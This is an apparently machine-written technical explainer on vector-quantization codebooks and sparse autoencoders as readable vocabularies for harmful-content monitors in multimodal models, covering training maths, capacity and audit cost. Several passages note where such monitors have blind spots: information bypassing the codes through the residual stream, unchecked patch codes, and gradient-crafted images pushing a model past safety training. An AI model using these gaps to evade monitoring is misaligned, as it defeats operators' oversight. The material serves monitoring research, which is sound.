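# Using discrete codebooks to make multimodal representations inspectable for safety monitoring

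## What a monitor has to read, and two ways to make it readable

A multimodal language model is an AI system that takes in text along with images, and often sound or video, and answers in text. Its operators usually want to check the inputs for harmful content, such as a picture of a mutilated body or a wiring diagram for a bomb. A program that does this is called a harmful-content monitor. It can examine the picture, the model's reply, or the numbers the model computes while processing the picture and producing the reply.

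The numbers in between are appealing to monitor because they hold whatever the model has extracted from the picture, but they are unreadable in their raw form. At each layer of the network, every word and every piece of the image has its own long vector of numbers, called its *activation*, and nothing in the vector marks which numbers concern knives and which concern kitchen tiles.

Two techniques rewrite activations in a vocabulary that a person might be able to read. *Vector quantization* (VQ) replaces each activation with the nearest item, or *code*, on a fixed, learned list called a *codebook*. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) writes the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. Both are *bottlenecks*, which force activations through a restricted vocabulary. An *entry* is an item in either vocabulary, so it can be a code or a latent.

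### From pixels to the language model

Most current systems chain together a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, a layout that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) treats as standard. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, so an image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide yields HW/P² vectors. The CLIP encoder also puts an extra learnable vector at the front of the sequence, which by the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image (*Beyond Token Stacking*, 2026). *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common version of CLIP produces 576 patch vectors and one whole-image vector, each 1,024 numbers long. The connector, often a single linear map, converts the patch vectors to the language model's input width, and the system then places them in one sequence with the vectors for the prompt's words.

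The system normally discards the whole-image vector at this point and passes the patch vectors to the language model. A monitor could read either, but both have drawbacks. CLIP learned by matching whole images to captions, so its whole-image vector is a natural place to look for what the picture shows, but the language model never receives it. There are hundreds of patch vectors, and many carry no information about the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that about 40% of the visual vectors entering the language model did not depend on the image.

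Newer models complicate the path further. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 before the connector, so each resulting vector covers a 56-by-56-pixel square. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one vector. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model, so a monitor that watches only the connector's main output would miss those features.

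Every word fragment in text comes from a finite vocabulary and has one fixed vector, whereas an image vector can take any value. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a security hole, because an attacker can use gradients to adjust pixels imperceptibly until the image vectors push the model past its safety training. It also makes image vectors hard for an auditor to read, because there is no list of possible vectors to check.

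### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some *neurons*, the individual numbers in an activation, are *monosemantic*, meaning they respond to only one concept. Activations would be easiest to read if every neuron were like this, but others are *polysemantic* and respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

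The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They had a network compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one feature switching on looks like its neighbours switching on a little. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. High-dimensional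 spaces have far more room than a plane, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

An example with colours shows why rarity matters so much. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places red, green and blue in a plane, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, made of one third of full red with no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, so nobody can tell from the vector which colour it encodes. If at most two of the three primaries may be present at once, each vector corresponds to only one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

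Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove how many features can be present at once before a simple readout can no longer identify them. If the feature directions are well spread in d dimensions, the worst-case limit is on the order of √d, which would be around 32 for CLIP's 1,024 dimensions. For randomly chosen combinations of features, the limit is much higher, on the order of d/log n, where n is the total number of features. These results assume that features are simply on or off and that their directions are known. In a real model, researchers first have to find the directions, and SAEs are an attempt to do that.

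There is some direct evidence that image activations add up in the way this account requires. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision transformer's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of an image containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's representations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, but the result supports treating an activation as a sum of parts.

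*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, and that safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Pictures of atrocities are presumably rare in training data, so the features most important for monitoring could be among the hardest to separate from others.

### What an auditor wants from a vocabulary

A codebook is a finite list that, according to Stanford AI Lab researchers who built codebooks into language models, specifies all the states a layer can be in at a given time. An auditor could in principle go through this list before deployment and decide which entries should raise an alarm. The list may also reveal things nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make this their main argument for SAEs in *Position*. They argue that a detector for a known concept requires someone to specify the concept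 beforehand, whereas an SAE enumerates concepts itself and leaves people to pick out the ones that matter.

The entries also need stable meanings. A short list doesn't help a monitor if the same entry fires on blood in one batch of images and on red curtains in the next.

Finally, an auditor should be able to trace each alarm to a codebook entry. If the monitor flags a holiday photograph, the auditor can then look at other images that trigger the same entry and check whether the entry is at fault. An ordinary classifier gives the auditor little more than a score. Alarms in Zhao and colleagues' system can be traced to an entry because each is based on a single code for the whole image.

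VQ and SAEs both provide the finite list by construction, but neither guarantees that the entries have stable meanings. Without stable meanings, a traceable alarm is of little use.

### Vector quantization, step by step

The version that later work builds on comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder turns the input x into a vector z. The codebook holds K codes e₁, …, e_K of the same length as z. The *nearest-code rule* picks the code at the smallest distance:

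$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert_2, \qquad z_q = e_k$$

Everything downstream then receives e_k in place of z, so a single index between 1 and K represents the whole vector. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned 128-by-128-pixel images into 32-by-32 grids of indices into a codebook of 512 vectors, which takes about 42.6 times fewer bits. The decoded images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

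Replacing z with its nearest code e_k makes training difficult. Networks learn by gradients, which record how a small change in each number would change the loss. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same but sometimes switches it abruptly, so no useful gradient passes through. The *straight-through* gradient works around this by copying the gradient at e_k onto z during the backward pass. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, writes this by feeding the decoder z + sg[e_k − z], where the stop-gradient operator sg leaves a value unchanged on the forward pass and treats it as a constant on the backward pass. The expression therefore equals e_k on the forward pass while letting the gradient reach z on the backward pass.

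This gets the encoder trained, but now the codes receive no gradient from the reconstruction. Two further terms deal with that. With a decoder D that tries to rebuild the input, the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - D(z_q) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the *codebook loss*, keeps z fixed and moves the chosen code towards it. The third, the *commitment loss*, keeps the code fixed and moves z towards it. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and found that results varied little for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

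Many implementations drop the codebook loss and set each code to a running average of the vectors assigned to it, which Lu describes as typically faster and more stable. Other variants leave the network unchanged. *ProtoQuant* (2026) freezes a vision network and fits a codebook to its patch features with the codebook loss alone, choosing codes by angle instead of distance. It needs no commitment loss because the encoder is frozen. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which uses codes to find concepts in a language model's activations, recomputes each code after training as the average of all the vectors assigned to it. A running average still reflects earlier training, so the recomputed one better summarizes what the code covers now.

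### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

An SAE keeps the idea of a learned list but lets several entries fire at once, each to its own degree. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h of d numbers and produces m latent values, where m is typically much larger than d. The decoder multiplies each latent value by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

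The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The remaining difference is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the chosen entries do not reproduce.

If all the latents could be active at once, having more latents than dimensions would make reconstruction trivially easy and useless. The function f and the loss therefore have to keep most of them at zero. Peng and colleagues reason that a dataset may span a great many concepts, but any one sentence or image contains only a few.

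The oldest way to get sparsity is an *L1 penalty*, which adds λ times the sum of the latent values to the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but it also makes the active ones too small, because the penalty grows with their values. *TopK* has no such penalty. It keeps the K largest latent values on each input and sets the others to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), TopK reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions less than those of other SAEs with the same squared error and the same number of active latents. However, K doesn't adjust to the complexity of the input, so an image of a blank wall gets as many latents as one of a crowded street.

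*JumpReLU* gives each latent a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) combines this with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their size. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. VQ has the same problem when it selects the nearest code, and both methods use a straight-through estimate to get around it. JumpReLU applies the estimate only in a narrow window around the threshold.

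### One vector, both ways

Suppose an activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the codebook contains the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The squared distances to the codes are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.02, so the nearest code, (0.7, 0.7), replaces the activation with a squared error of 0.02. During training, the codebook loss would move that code slightly towards (0.8, 0.6), and the commitment loss would move the encoder's output towards the code.

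An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the vector exactly with two active latents, at 0.8 and 0.6. If TopK allows only one, it keeps the 0.8 and drops the 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 keeps both latents but shrinks them to 0.7 and 0.5, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 on each latent would keep both at full size here, but would keep only the first for the vector (0.9, 0.1).

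The code gets 0.02 and the single latent 0.36 because the codebook happened to have an entry for the combination and the SAE did not. If the SAE had a third direction along the diagonal, one latent would also get down to 0.02, so the difference does not show that codes are more accurate than single latents.

Codes differ from SAE features in two lasting ways. First, a code doesn't record intensity. If the activation doubles from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2), the nearest code is still (0.7, 0.7), now with a squared error of 1.06, while the SAE gives 1.6 and 1.2. Second, codes merge neighbours. Both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) map to (0.7, 0.7), so they can't be told apart from the index.

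If the first direction stood for "knife" and the second for "person", the SAE would show both concepts with their strengths, and someone would have to write a rule for when the pair is alarming. The codebook would show one entry for knife-with-person, which is closer to what a monitor needs to flag, but it needs a separate code for every combination worth distinguishing. Klindt and colleagues' examples of elephants and pink balls suggest that image activations are built up additively, which favours the SAE as a description, but the codebook's single index is easier to act on for an alarm.

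In an SAE, doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent value leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a latent value of 0.8 is meaningful only relative to the direction's length. Alarm thresholds therefore do not carry over from one dictionary to another unless both fix those lengths in the same way.

### Four claims about a dictionary

People who say that a codebook or an SAE "works" may mean different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 SAE studies, with a literature cutoff in October 2026, and separated four claims that authors often conflate. The distinctions apply equally well to codebooks.

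Low reconstruction error does not establish the claim that a dictionary recovers the features actually present in the activations. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) can be reconstructed with zero error either as 0.8 of (1, 0) plus 0.6 of (0, 1), or as 1.0 of the single direction (0.8, 0.6). Researchers can measure recovery directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the true features. Even there, recovery can be very sensitive to the choice of K, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps active for each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 true features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K at 20 but 23.4% with K at 50.

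A separate claim is that people can describe the codebook entries. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis that must predict which unseen inputs will activate the entry and which similar-looking ones will not. A label someone wrote after viewing a few top examples counts as weak evidence.

The claim that the model uses the entries is a claim about *faithfulness*, meaning that an entry shows information the model itself relies on to produce its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct a small case in which changing an entry changes the output even though the model doesn't normally rely on that entry. The model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Copying A's value for an entry along the direction (1,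 1, 0) into B turns B into (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. But A and B differ along this direction only because of the first number, which doesn't affect the output. The intervention carries that difference into the second number, which does affect the output but is zero for both inputs in normal operation. The entry therefore distinguishes A from B and can steer the model, but it plays no part in how the model normally produces its output.

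The last claim is that the entries help with some task, and whether they do depends heavily on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of the language a text is written in. One system deletes that information from the vectors to improve multilingual search, while another strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language.

A monitor that only has to catch bad images needs only the last of these claims to hold. An auditor who wants to know why it flagged a photograph also needs the descriptions to be accurate. Claiming that the monitor shows what the model is *about to act on* requires faithfulness. A VQ bottleneck that the model runs through gives some assurance of this. Later layers receive the code and nothing else from the original vector, so the code certainly matters, though its label may still name the wrong property. An SAE that only reads activations, without changing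 what later layers receive, gives no such assurance.

Most of the evidence on all four claims comes from text. Only 12 of the 138 studies have speech or multimodal models as their main topic, and 11 of those are from 2026. This is partly because the survey covers language processing and includes other modalities only as extensions. Even so, Lamsiyah and colleagues coded only one of the studies that deal with speech or images as using SAE features to predict or diagnose an outcome, which is what a monitor does.

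## Choosing where the bottleneck goes and how much it may carry

Before training a vocabulary, a builder has to decide where to put it. It can go inside the network, so that later layers work from codes. It can go at the image input, so that the language model receives a picture as a string of codes, much as it receives text as word fragments. Or it can sit beside a finished model and read a copy of the activations without changing the model.

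A codebook built into the model limits what later layers can use, provided no information bypasses the codes. Adding one requires retraining and usually makes the model somewhat less capable. A codebook can also encode a model's activations separately, without changing how the model works. Anyone with access to the activations can add this kind at any time, but the model keeps using whatever information the codes miss.

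### Codes inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran the main test of codes inside a network. They fine-tuned pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with codebooks in every layer. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which bring information from one token's position to another, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. They put the codebooks on the heads, the feedforward blocks, or both.

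Their selection rule compares angles instead of distances, and it can pick several codes at once. For an activation a and codes c₁, …, c_C, it finds the set S of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity and replaces a with their plain sum:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}, \qquad \hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The sum has no weights, so a code is either on or off. Take the activation (0.8, 0.6) again, with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.99. With k = 2 the output is (0.7, 0.7) + (1, 0) = (1.7, 0.7), nearly twice as long as the activation. The rule ignores length, so training has to bring the codes to a sensible size. The fine-tuning loss therefore has two parts:

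$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat a,\ \mathrm{sg}[a]\big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The second term pulls the sum of the chosen codes towards the activation. The stop-gradient sg prevents this term from also pulling the activation towards the codes, so it is the codebook loss of ordinary VQ without the commitment loss. Tamkin and colleagues found that letting the second term change the activations damaged the model.

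The network still has to adapt to the codes, which it does by training on L_LM. On Wikipedia text, a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on its attention heads predicted about 46% of next tokens correctly. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%, and to 28% when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct activations. The original network evidently relied on much information that the codes could not carry. An auditor who reads the fine-tuned model's codes is therefore inspecting a new network rather than the original, a drawback they acknowledge.

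### A test with known answers

Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset with known features to check whether codes correspond to real features. A simple machine moves among 100 numbered states, and from each state it can go to ten others with equal probability. A run such as 18, 00, 39 becomes the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and a four-layer transformer has to predict the next digit. The transformer must infer the machine's current state to predict well.

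One model had codebooks on both its attention heads and its feedforward blocks, with only one code active in each. Some codes fired on a particular state, such as one that fired on the 0 of state 40. Others fired on a state together with the digit that followed it. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in a layer, so the network could not have given each combination its own neuron. The codes were therefore separating features that the neurons held in superposition.

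The codes were also much more precise than the neurons. On average, 97.1% of a state code's firings fell on the right state, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron for each state when its threshold was set to catch the same share of that state's occurrences as the code did.

To test whether the model used the codes, they then replaced the active state codes with those for another state at 500 random transitions. Replacing the codes in the feedforward layers shifted the prediction almost entirely to what the model would have predicted from the other state. Replacing them in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect. The model evidently stored the state in several layers, so no single code controlled it.

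The model with these clean codes gives the best evidence for readable codes, but only 63.65% of the transitions it generated were valid, about a third less than the 96.77% without codebooks. Validity rose when more codes were allowed at once, to 76.32% at k = 4, 91.53% at k = 16 and 95.82% at k = 128, although codebook sizes also differed between these models. A model with one code per head and no codebooks on the feedforward blocks reached 96.39%.

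The codes also differed by depth. In the earliest layer, nearly all the relevant codes fired for a single state or combination. Later layers merged states that tended to have similar next-token predictions. If image codes behave the same way, early codes would group pictures by what they show, and late codes by what the model is about to do with them. A surgical photograph and a picture of a stabbing might share a late code because both lead to a refusal.

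### Natural text, and the price

Tamkin and colleagues went on to two real language models. A one-layer model of children's stories lost little: its loss rose from 1.57 to 1.66 with eight codes per head. The 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model fared worse on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Loss on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 410M parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| 410M, codebooks on heads, k = 64 | 2.55 |
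| 410M, codebooks on heads, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| 410M, codebooks on feedforward blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 |
| 160M parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 |

The k = 8 version used for the analysis performs about as well as a model with 160 million parameters. By that measure, adding the codebooks reduces performance about as much as removing 60% of the network's parameters. The codebooks also slowed generation from 14.8 tokens per second to 7.2 with a fast search algorithm, and to 4.6 without it. Splitting each activation into 16 pieces, with a separate codebook for each, partly fixes the poor result for feedforward blocks. It lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.57, but it multiplies the number of lists to read.

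Many codes had recognisable meanings, such as months, years in the 2000s or names beginning with B. But a code did not always fire on the obvious word. One that fired around fights in the children's stories could fire on "the" and not on the "quarrel" next to it. If image codes do this, a code for a harmful object may fire on a patch that doesn't show the object.

The codes had over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons at detecting simple text patterns. The codes were chosen because they already looked interpretable, so this result probably overstates their advantage somewhat.

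They also used the codes to steer the text. They looked for codes active on more than half the tokens in a passage, kept those that seemed to track a topic, and switched them on at every step of generation. The share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one code in each relevant codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. For video games, the share rose from 2.5% to 55% and 75%. *Codebook Features* (2024), the conference version, also steers pronoun gender. These results show that the codes affect the output, which supports basing an alarm on them, but they don't show how often such an alarm would be wrong.

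### What travels around the codes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every head and feedforward block adds its output to that vector. Tamkin and colleagues quantized the outputs before this addition and left the stream alone, because deep networks train badly without a residual stream. If only the heads have codebooks, each token's starting vector and everything the feedforward blocks add therefore reach later layers unquantized.

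Attention is the only way for information to move between positions, so with codebooks on the attention heads, any information from earlier tokens that affects a model's answer must pass through codes. In a multimodal model, information about the image could reach the answer only through the heads, which would make them a natural place to monitor it. However, the image vectors themselves would remain in the residual stream at their own positions, where they can take any value. Adding codebooks to the feedforward blocks would not change this.

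All of this is hypothetical for images, since Tamkin and colleagues tested no visual data. The 410-million-parameter model also has a large number of codes. It has 24 layers of 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook of 10,000 codes, which makes 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes.

In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) placed a single codebook of 25,000 codes in the third encoder layer of a small translation model. They put it after the addition to the residual stream, so nothing could pass that point uncoded. They report that using one code per activation hurt performance too much, so they used eight. They wanted to delete topics from the model, and having a single codebook made it easier to find the codes to delete.

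Nobody appears to have published a version of Codebook Features for a much larger language model or for a multimodal model. Computational overhead is one likely reason. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) objects that the method changes the architecture substantially, slows the model down and rests mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. The last objection is fair for the natural-text results but not for the state machine, where the precision and code-swapping tests gave clear quantitative results. More worrying for scaling, Tamkin and colleagues themselves reported that most codes in their one-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but many in the larger models did not.

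### Codes at the image input

Codes have scaled much better at the image input. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe openly released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that receive every image as codes. The team added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to the text vocabulary. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens, and the language model looks up a vector for each, just as it does for text.

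Their reasons concern training, not oversight. The model can learn to predict the next image code the same way it predicts the next word, so it can learn from pictures without captions. The team also converts each picture to codes only once, and training then runs about as fast as on text alone. A side effect useful for monitoring is that an operator can store any image as a list of whole numbers that contains everything the language model received about the picture.

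Xu and colleagues note that Google, by contrast, dropped the separate image encoder from one version of Gemma 4 but still feeds the model continuous vectors made from raw patches. A monitor for such a model would need a separate codebook to turn those vectors into discrete codes.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Meituan, uses *residual vector quantization* to address the usual objection to image codes, that a finite list can't hold enough detail. The system subtracts the nearest code from the activation, quantizes what is left with another codebook, and can repeat the step. In the running example, the nearest code to (0.8, 0.6) is (0.7, 0.7), which leaves (0.1, −0.1). If the next codebook contains that vector, the two codes together reproduce the activation exactly. With L codebooks of K codes each, the system can express K^L combinations, while a reader has L ×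 K codes to look at.

The method seems to work. *LongCat-Next*, a 68.5-billion-parameter model that reads and generates images, reports better scores on visual understanding than a comparable Qwen3-VL model with continuous inputs. *G-STAR* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training a small language model on the same data with either 16 discrete codes per image position or continuous features. The average score was 64.7 with the codes and 64.6 with continuous features. The set-up slightly favoured the codes, because the continuous encoder came from an existing model without further training.

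Residual codes are harder for an auditor to read than you would expect from the scores. Each later code corrects what the earlier ones missed, so the same code may mean one thing on skin and another on sky. The number of codes to read stays manageable, but many of them may have no meaning of their own.

*LongCat-Next* also gives a useful definition of what codes ought to preserve, which it calls *semantic completeness*. If I is an image, z its codes and Q any question about the image, then the probabilities of the possible answers A should be nearly the same either way:

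$$P(A \mid z, Q) \approx P(A \mid I, Q)$$

A harmful-content monitor needs the codebook to preserve only the information that answers one question, or a handful. Good average benchmark scores don't guarantee this, because general benchmarks presumably contain few pictures of atrocities or bomb diagrams. A codebook could lose the details in those images without lowering its score.

Input codes also let a monitor inspect only what the language model receives, because every later layer computes continuous activations again. A photograph of a chemistry bench and a question may each look harmless but be dangerous together, and no image code could reveal that.

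### A vocabulary beside a frozen model

SAEs normally sit beside the model, and codebooks can too. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC) fits 400 codes to the last-layer activations of frozen language models, separately for each of three text-classification tasks: film-review sentiment, toxicity in online comments and news topics. The tokens that share a code make up its concept, and the concepts found in news stories included baseball players, clinical drugs and market indicators. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also uses a codebook to find concepts in language models.

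Fitting such a codebook takes little time or memory. With 500,000 activations, VQLC took about nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory. K-means, a standard way to sort vectors into groups, took about seven minutes but needed 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, used 229 gigabytes at 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets.

To check whether the concepts mattered to the model, the authors removed them and watched the prediction. They subtracted from the activation h its component along v, the concept's average vector:

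$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On Qwen3.5-2B, removing a VQLC concept changed confidence by 0.304 on toxic comments, against 0.093 for a concept built from the strongest latent of a ready-made SAE. On news topics, the figures were 0.444 and 0.338. The codebook's concepts were also active far more often on the toxicity test set, at a rate of 0.78 against 0.20.

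This doesn't establish that codebooks are better than SAEs. Each SAE concept was built by averaging activations that shared a latent, which is not how an SAE represents concepts. Switching off the five strongest latents instead raised the change on toxic comments to 0.327, above the codebook's figure, although it altered the predicted label in only 28% of cases, against 57% for the codebook. With Gemma 3 on news topics, the same method gave 0.229, against 0.180 for VQLC. The codebook was also trained on each task's own data, an advantage the general-purpose SAEs lacked. For a builder with a fixed task and plenty of examples, a small codebook looks competitive. The results provide little evidence about images, or about harms that the training data did not cover.

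A codebook beside the model also can't stop the model from using information in the activation that the codes leave out. When Tamkin and colleagues forced a frozen model to run on codes alone, accuracy dropped from about 51% to 31% at best. Their codebooks sat in all 24 layers, so errors could build up, and a codebook in a single layer would presumably reduce accuracy less. Still, a monitor that reads only the codes could miss much of what the model uses.

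### Counting the bits

It is possible to put an upper limit on what each vocabulary can carry. Choosing one code out of K conveys at most log₂ K bits. Choosing k codes out of C, in no particular order, conveys at most

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

bits. Zhao and colleagues, whose system uses one code for the whole image and another for each patch, have 128 whole-image codes, so the whole-image code carries 7 bits. Each of the 576 patches gets one of 16,000 codes, worth just under 14 bits, and together they carry about 8,000. The original picture, at 336 by 336 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, takes up 2.7 million.

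For an SAE with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active, the set of active latents carries about 330 bits per activation. Storing each active latent's strength with 8 bits would add 256 bits. With one activation per patch, the sets alone carry about 190,000 bits per image, over twenty times as many as the patch codes. This larger capacity is the main reason to expect an SAE to keep more detail.

The strengths make this extra information harder to read. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a network could use one direction for several features, with low, medium and high values each having a different effect. They also worry that many weak activations can carry information that nobody looks at. TopK removes most of the second problem, but the first applies to any SAE. Codes avoid both, but they don't record intensity, so "slightly bloody" and "very bloody" need separate codes or combinations of codes.

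These figures are upper limits. If a codebook has 128 codes but images use only 16 of them, as can happen with codebook collapse, it carries at most 4 bits. The bits it carries also may not be useful. Seven bits are plenty for a yes-or-no alarm, but the alarm fails if training assigns images of kitchen knives and knife attacks to the same code.

### A list short enough to read

The length of the list is what matters to the auditor. The table gives the number of entries, the most information they can carry, and the time one person would need to read them all at two minutes per entry.

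| Vocabulary | Entries | Capacity | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image codes of Zhao and colleagues | 128 | 7 bits per image | 4 hours |
| *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* | 400 | 9 bits per token | 13 hours |
| Patch codes of Zhao and colleagues | 16,000 | 8,000 bits per image | 530 hours |
| SAE with 32 active latents | 16,384 | 330 bits per activation, plus strengths | 550 hours |
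| Image codes of Xu and colleagues | 131,072 | 17,000 bits per 512-by-512 image | 4,400 hours |
| Attention codes of Tamkin and colleagues, k = 8 | 3.84 million | 35,000 bits per token | 128,000 hours |

One person could read the whole-image codes in a morning. The image codes in Apertus 1.5 would take more than two working years, and the attention codes would take over sixty. Automated labelling would help, though someone would then have to check the labels. *UniWeTok* (2026) is the extreme case, a tokenizer whose codebook has 2¹²⁸ entries, far too many for anyone to read. Each token carries up to 128 bits. An auditor could at most study the 128 binary digits one at a time, which would work only if each digit has a meaning.

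A system can gain capacity without a larger codebook by combining codes. Choosing eight codes from 10,000 gives about 2⁹¹ possible sets. But reading all 10,000 codes doesn't tell an auditor what every set means, and whether content is harmful often depends on the combination, as with a knife and a person.

A larger codebook does not always work better. VQLC tested 200, 400 and 800 codes on news topic classification, and removing the assigned concept changed the predicted label in 82%, 88% and 79% of cases. But the task has only four labels, so even 200 codes provided ample capacity. A monitor that has to tell a war photograph from a frame from a film needs finer distinctions.

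Another option is to order the information so that a monitor can stop reading early. One-D-Piece, a tokenizer described in *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026), represents an image with 1 to 256 tokens and puts the most important content in the first ones. The later tokens would mostly hold fine detail, but a monitor that skipped them could miss something harmful in a small part of the image, such as a line of instructions on a label.

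An auditor can also keep a large dictionary and read only the entries that fire on known harmful images. This takes far less work, but the auditor loses the chance to discover dangers that nobody thought to look for.

Zhao and colleagues use two codebooks. One has 128 codes for the whole image and is used to decide whether to raise an alarm. The other has 16,000 codes for image patches and gives the language model its detail. The language model never receives the whole-image code. If that code is judged harmless, the patch codes go through unchecked, and they can carry about 8,000 bits about the image, far more than the 7 bits the whole-image code can hold.

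## Training the dictionary and counting the entries that never fire

The capacities above assume that images use every entry, but often they don't. A *dead entry* is a code or latent that never or almost never fires on real data. *Codebook collapse* occurs when training ends with most inputs assigned to a small share of the codes. Dead entries waste capacity and also make auditing harder, because an entry for something rare and harmful can look exactly like a dead one.

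### How codes die

Training moves a code only when it is the nearest code to some input, so unused codes stay where they are. This would do little harm if the image vectors were also fixed, but the encoder usually trains at the same time, and every step shifts the vectors of all images, including those outside the current batch. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute codebook collapse to this mismatch between moving vectors and unused codes that stay still.

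Suppose the codes are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and pictures of knives land on (0.9, 0.1). Their nearest code is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.02. A training step on other pictures then changes the encoder, and the knife pictures now land on (0.9, 0.5). The squared distance to (1, 0) is now 0.26, while the distance to (0.7, 0.7) is only 0.08, so the knife pictures update (0.7, 0.7) from now on. If nothing else lands near (1, 0), that code stays where it is while the encoder keeps changing.

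Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *NSVQ* that collapse then reinforces itself, because the remaining codes fit the vectors less well, which makes the straight-through gradient less accurate and destabilises the encoder further. They tested this by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. Faster-moving encoders left far fewer codes in use and produced much worse images. When they also updated the neighbouring codes and replaced unused ones, the encoder still moved faster at higher learning rates, but code usage barely changed. Codes can therefore stay in use while the encoder drifts, provided they can follow it.

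Starting the codes in good positions doesn't solve the problem. In another test, they trained an autoencoder without a codebook, placed the codes with k-means, and only then switched on quantization, but codebook usage still fell.

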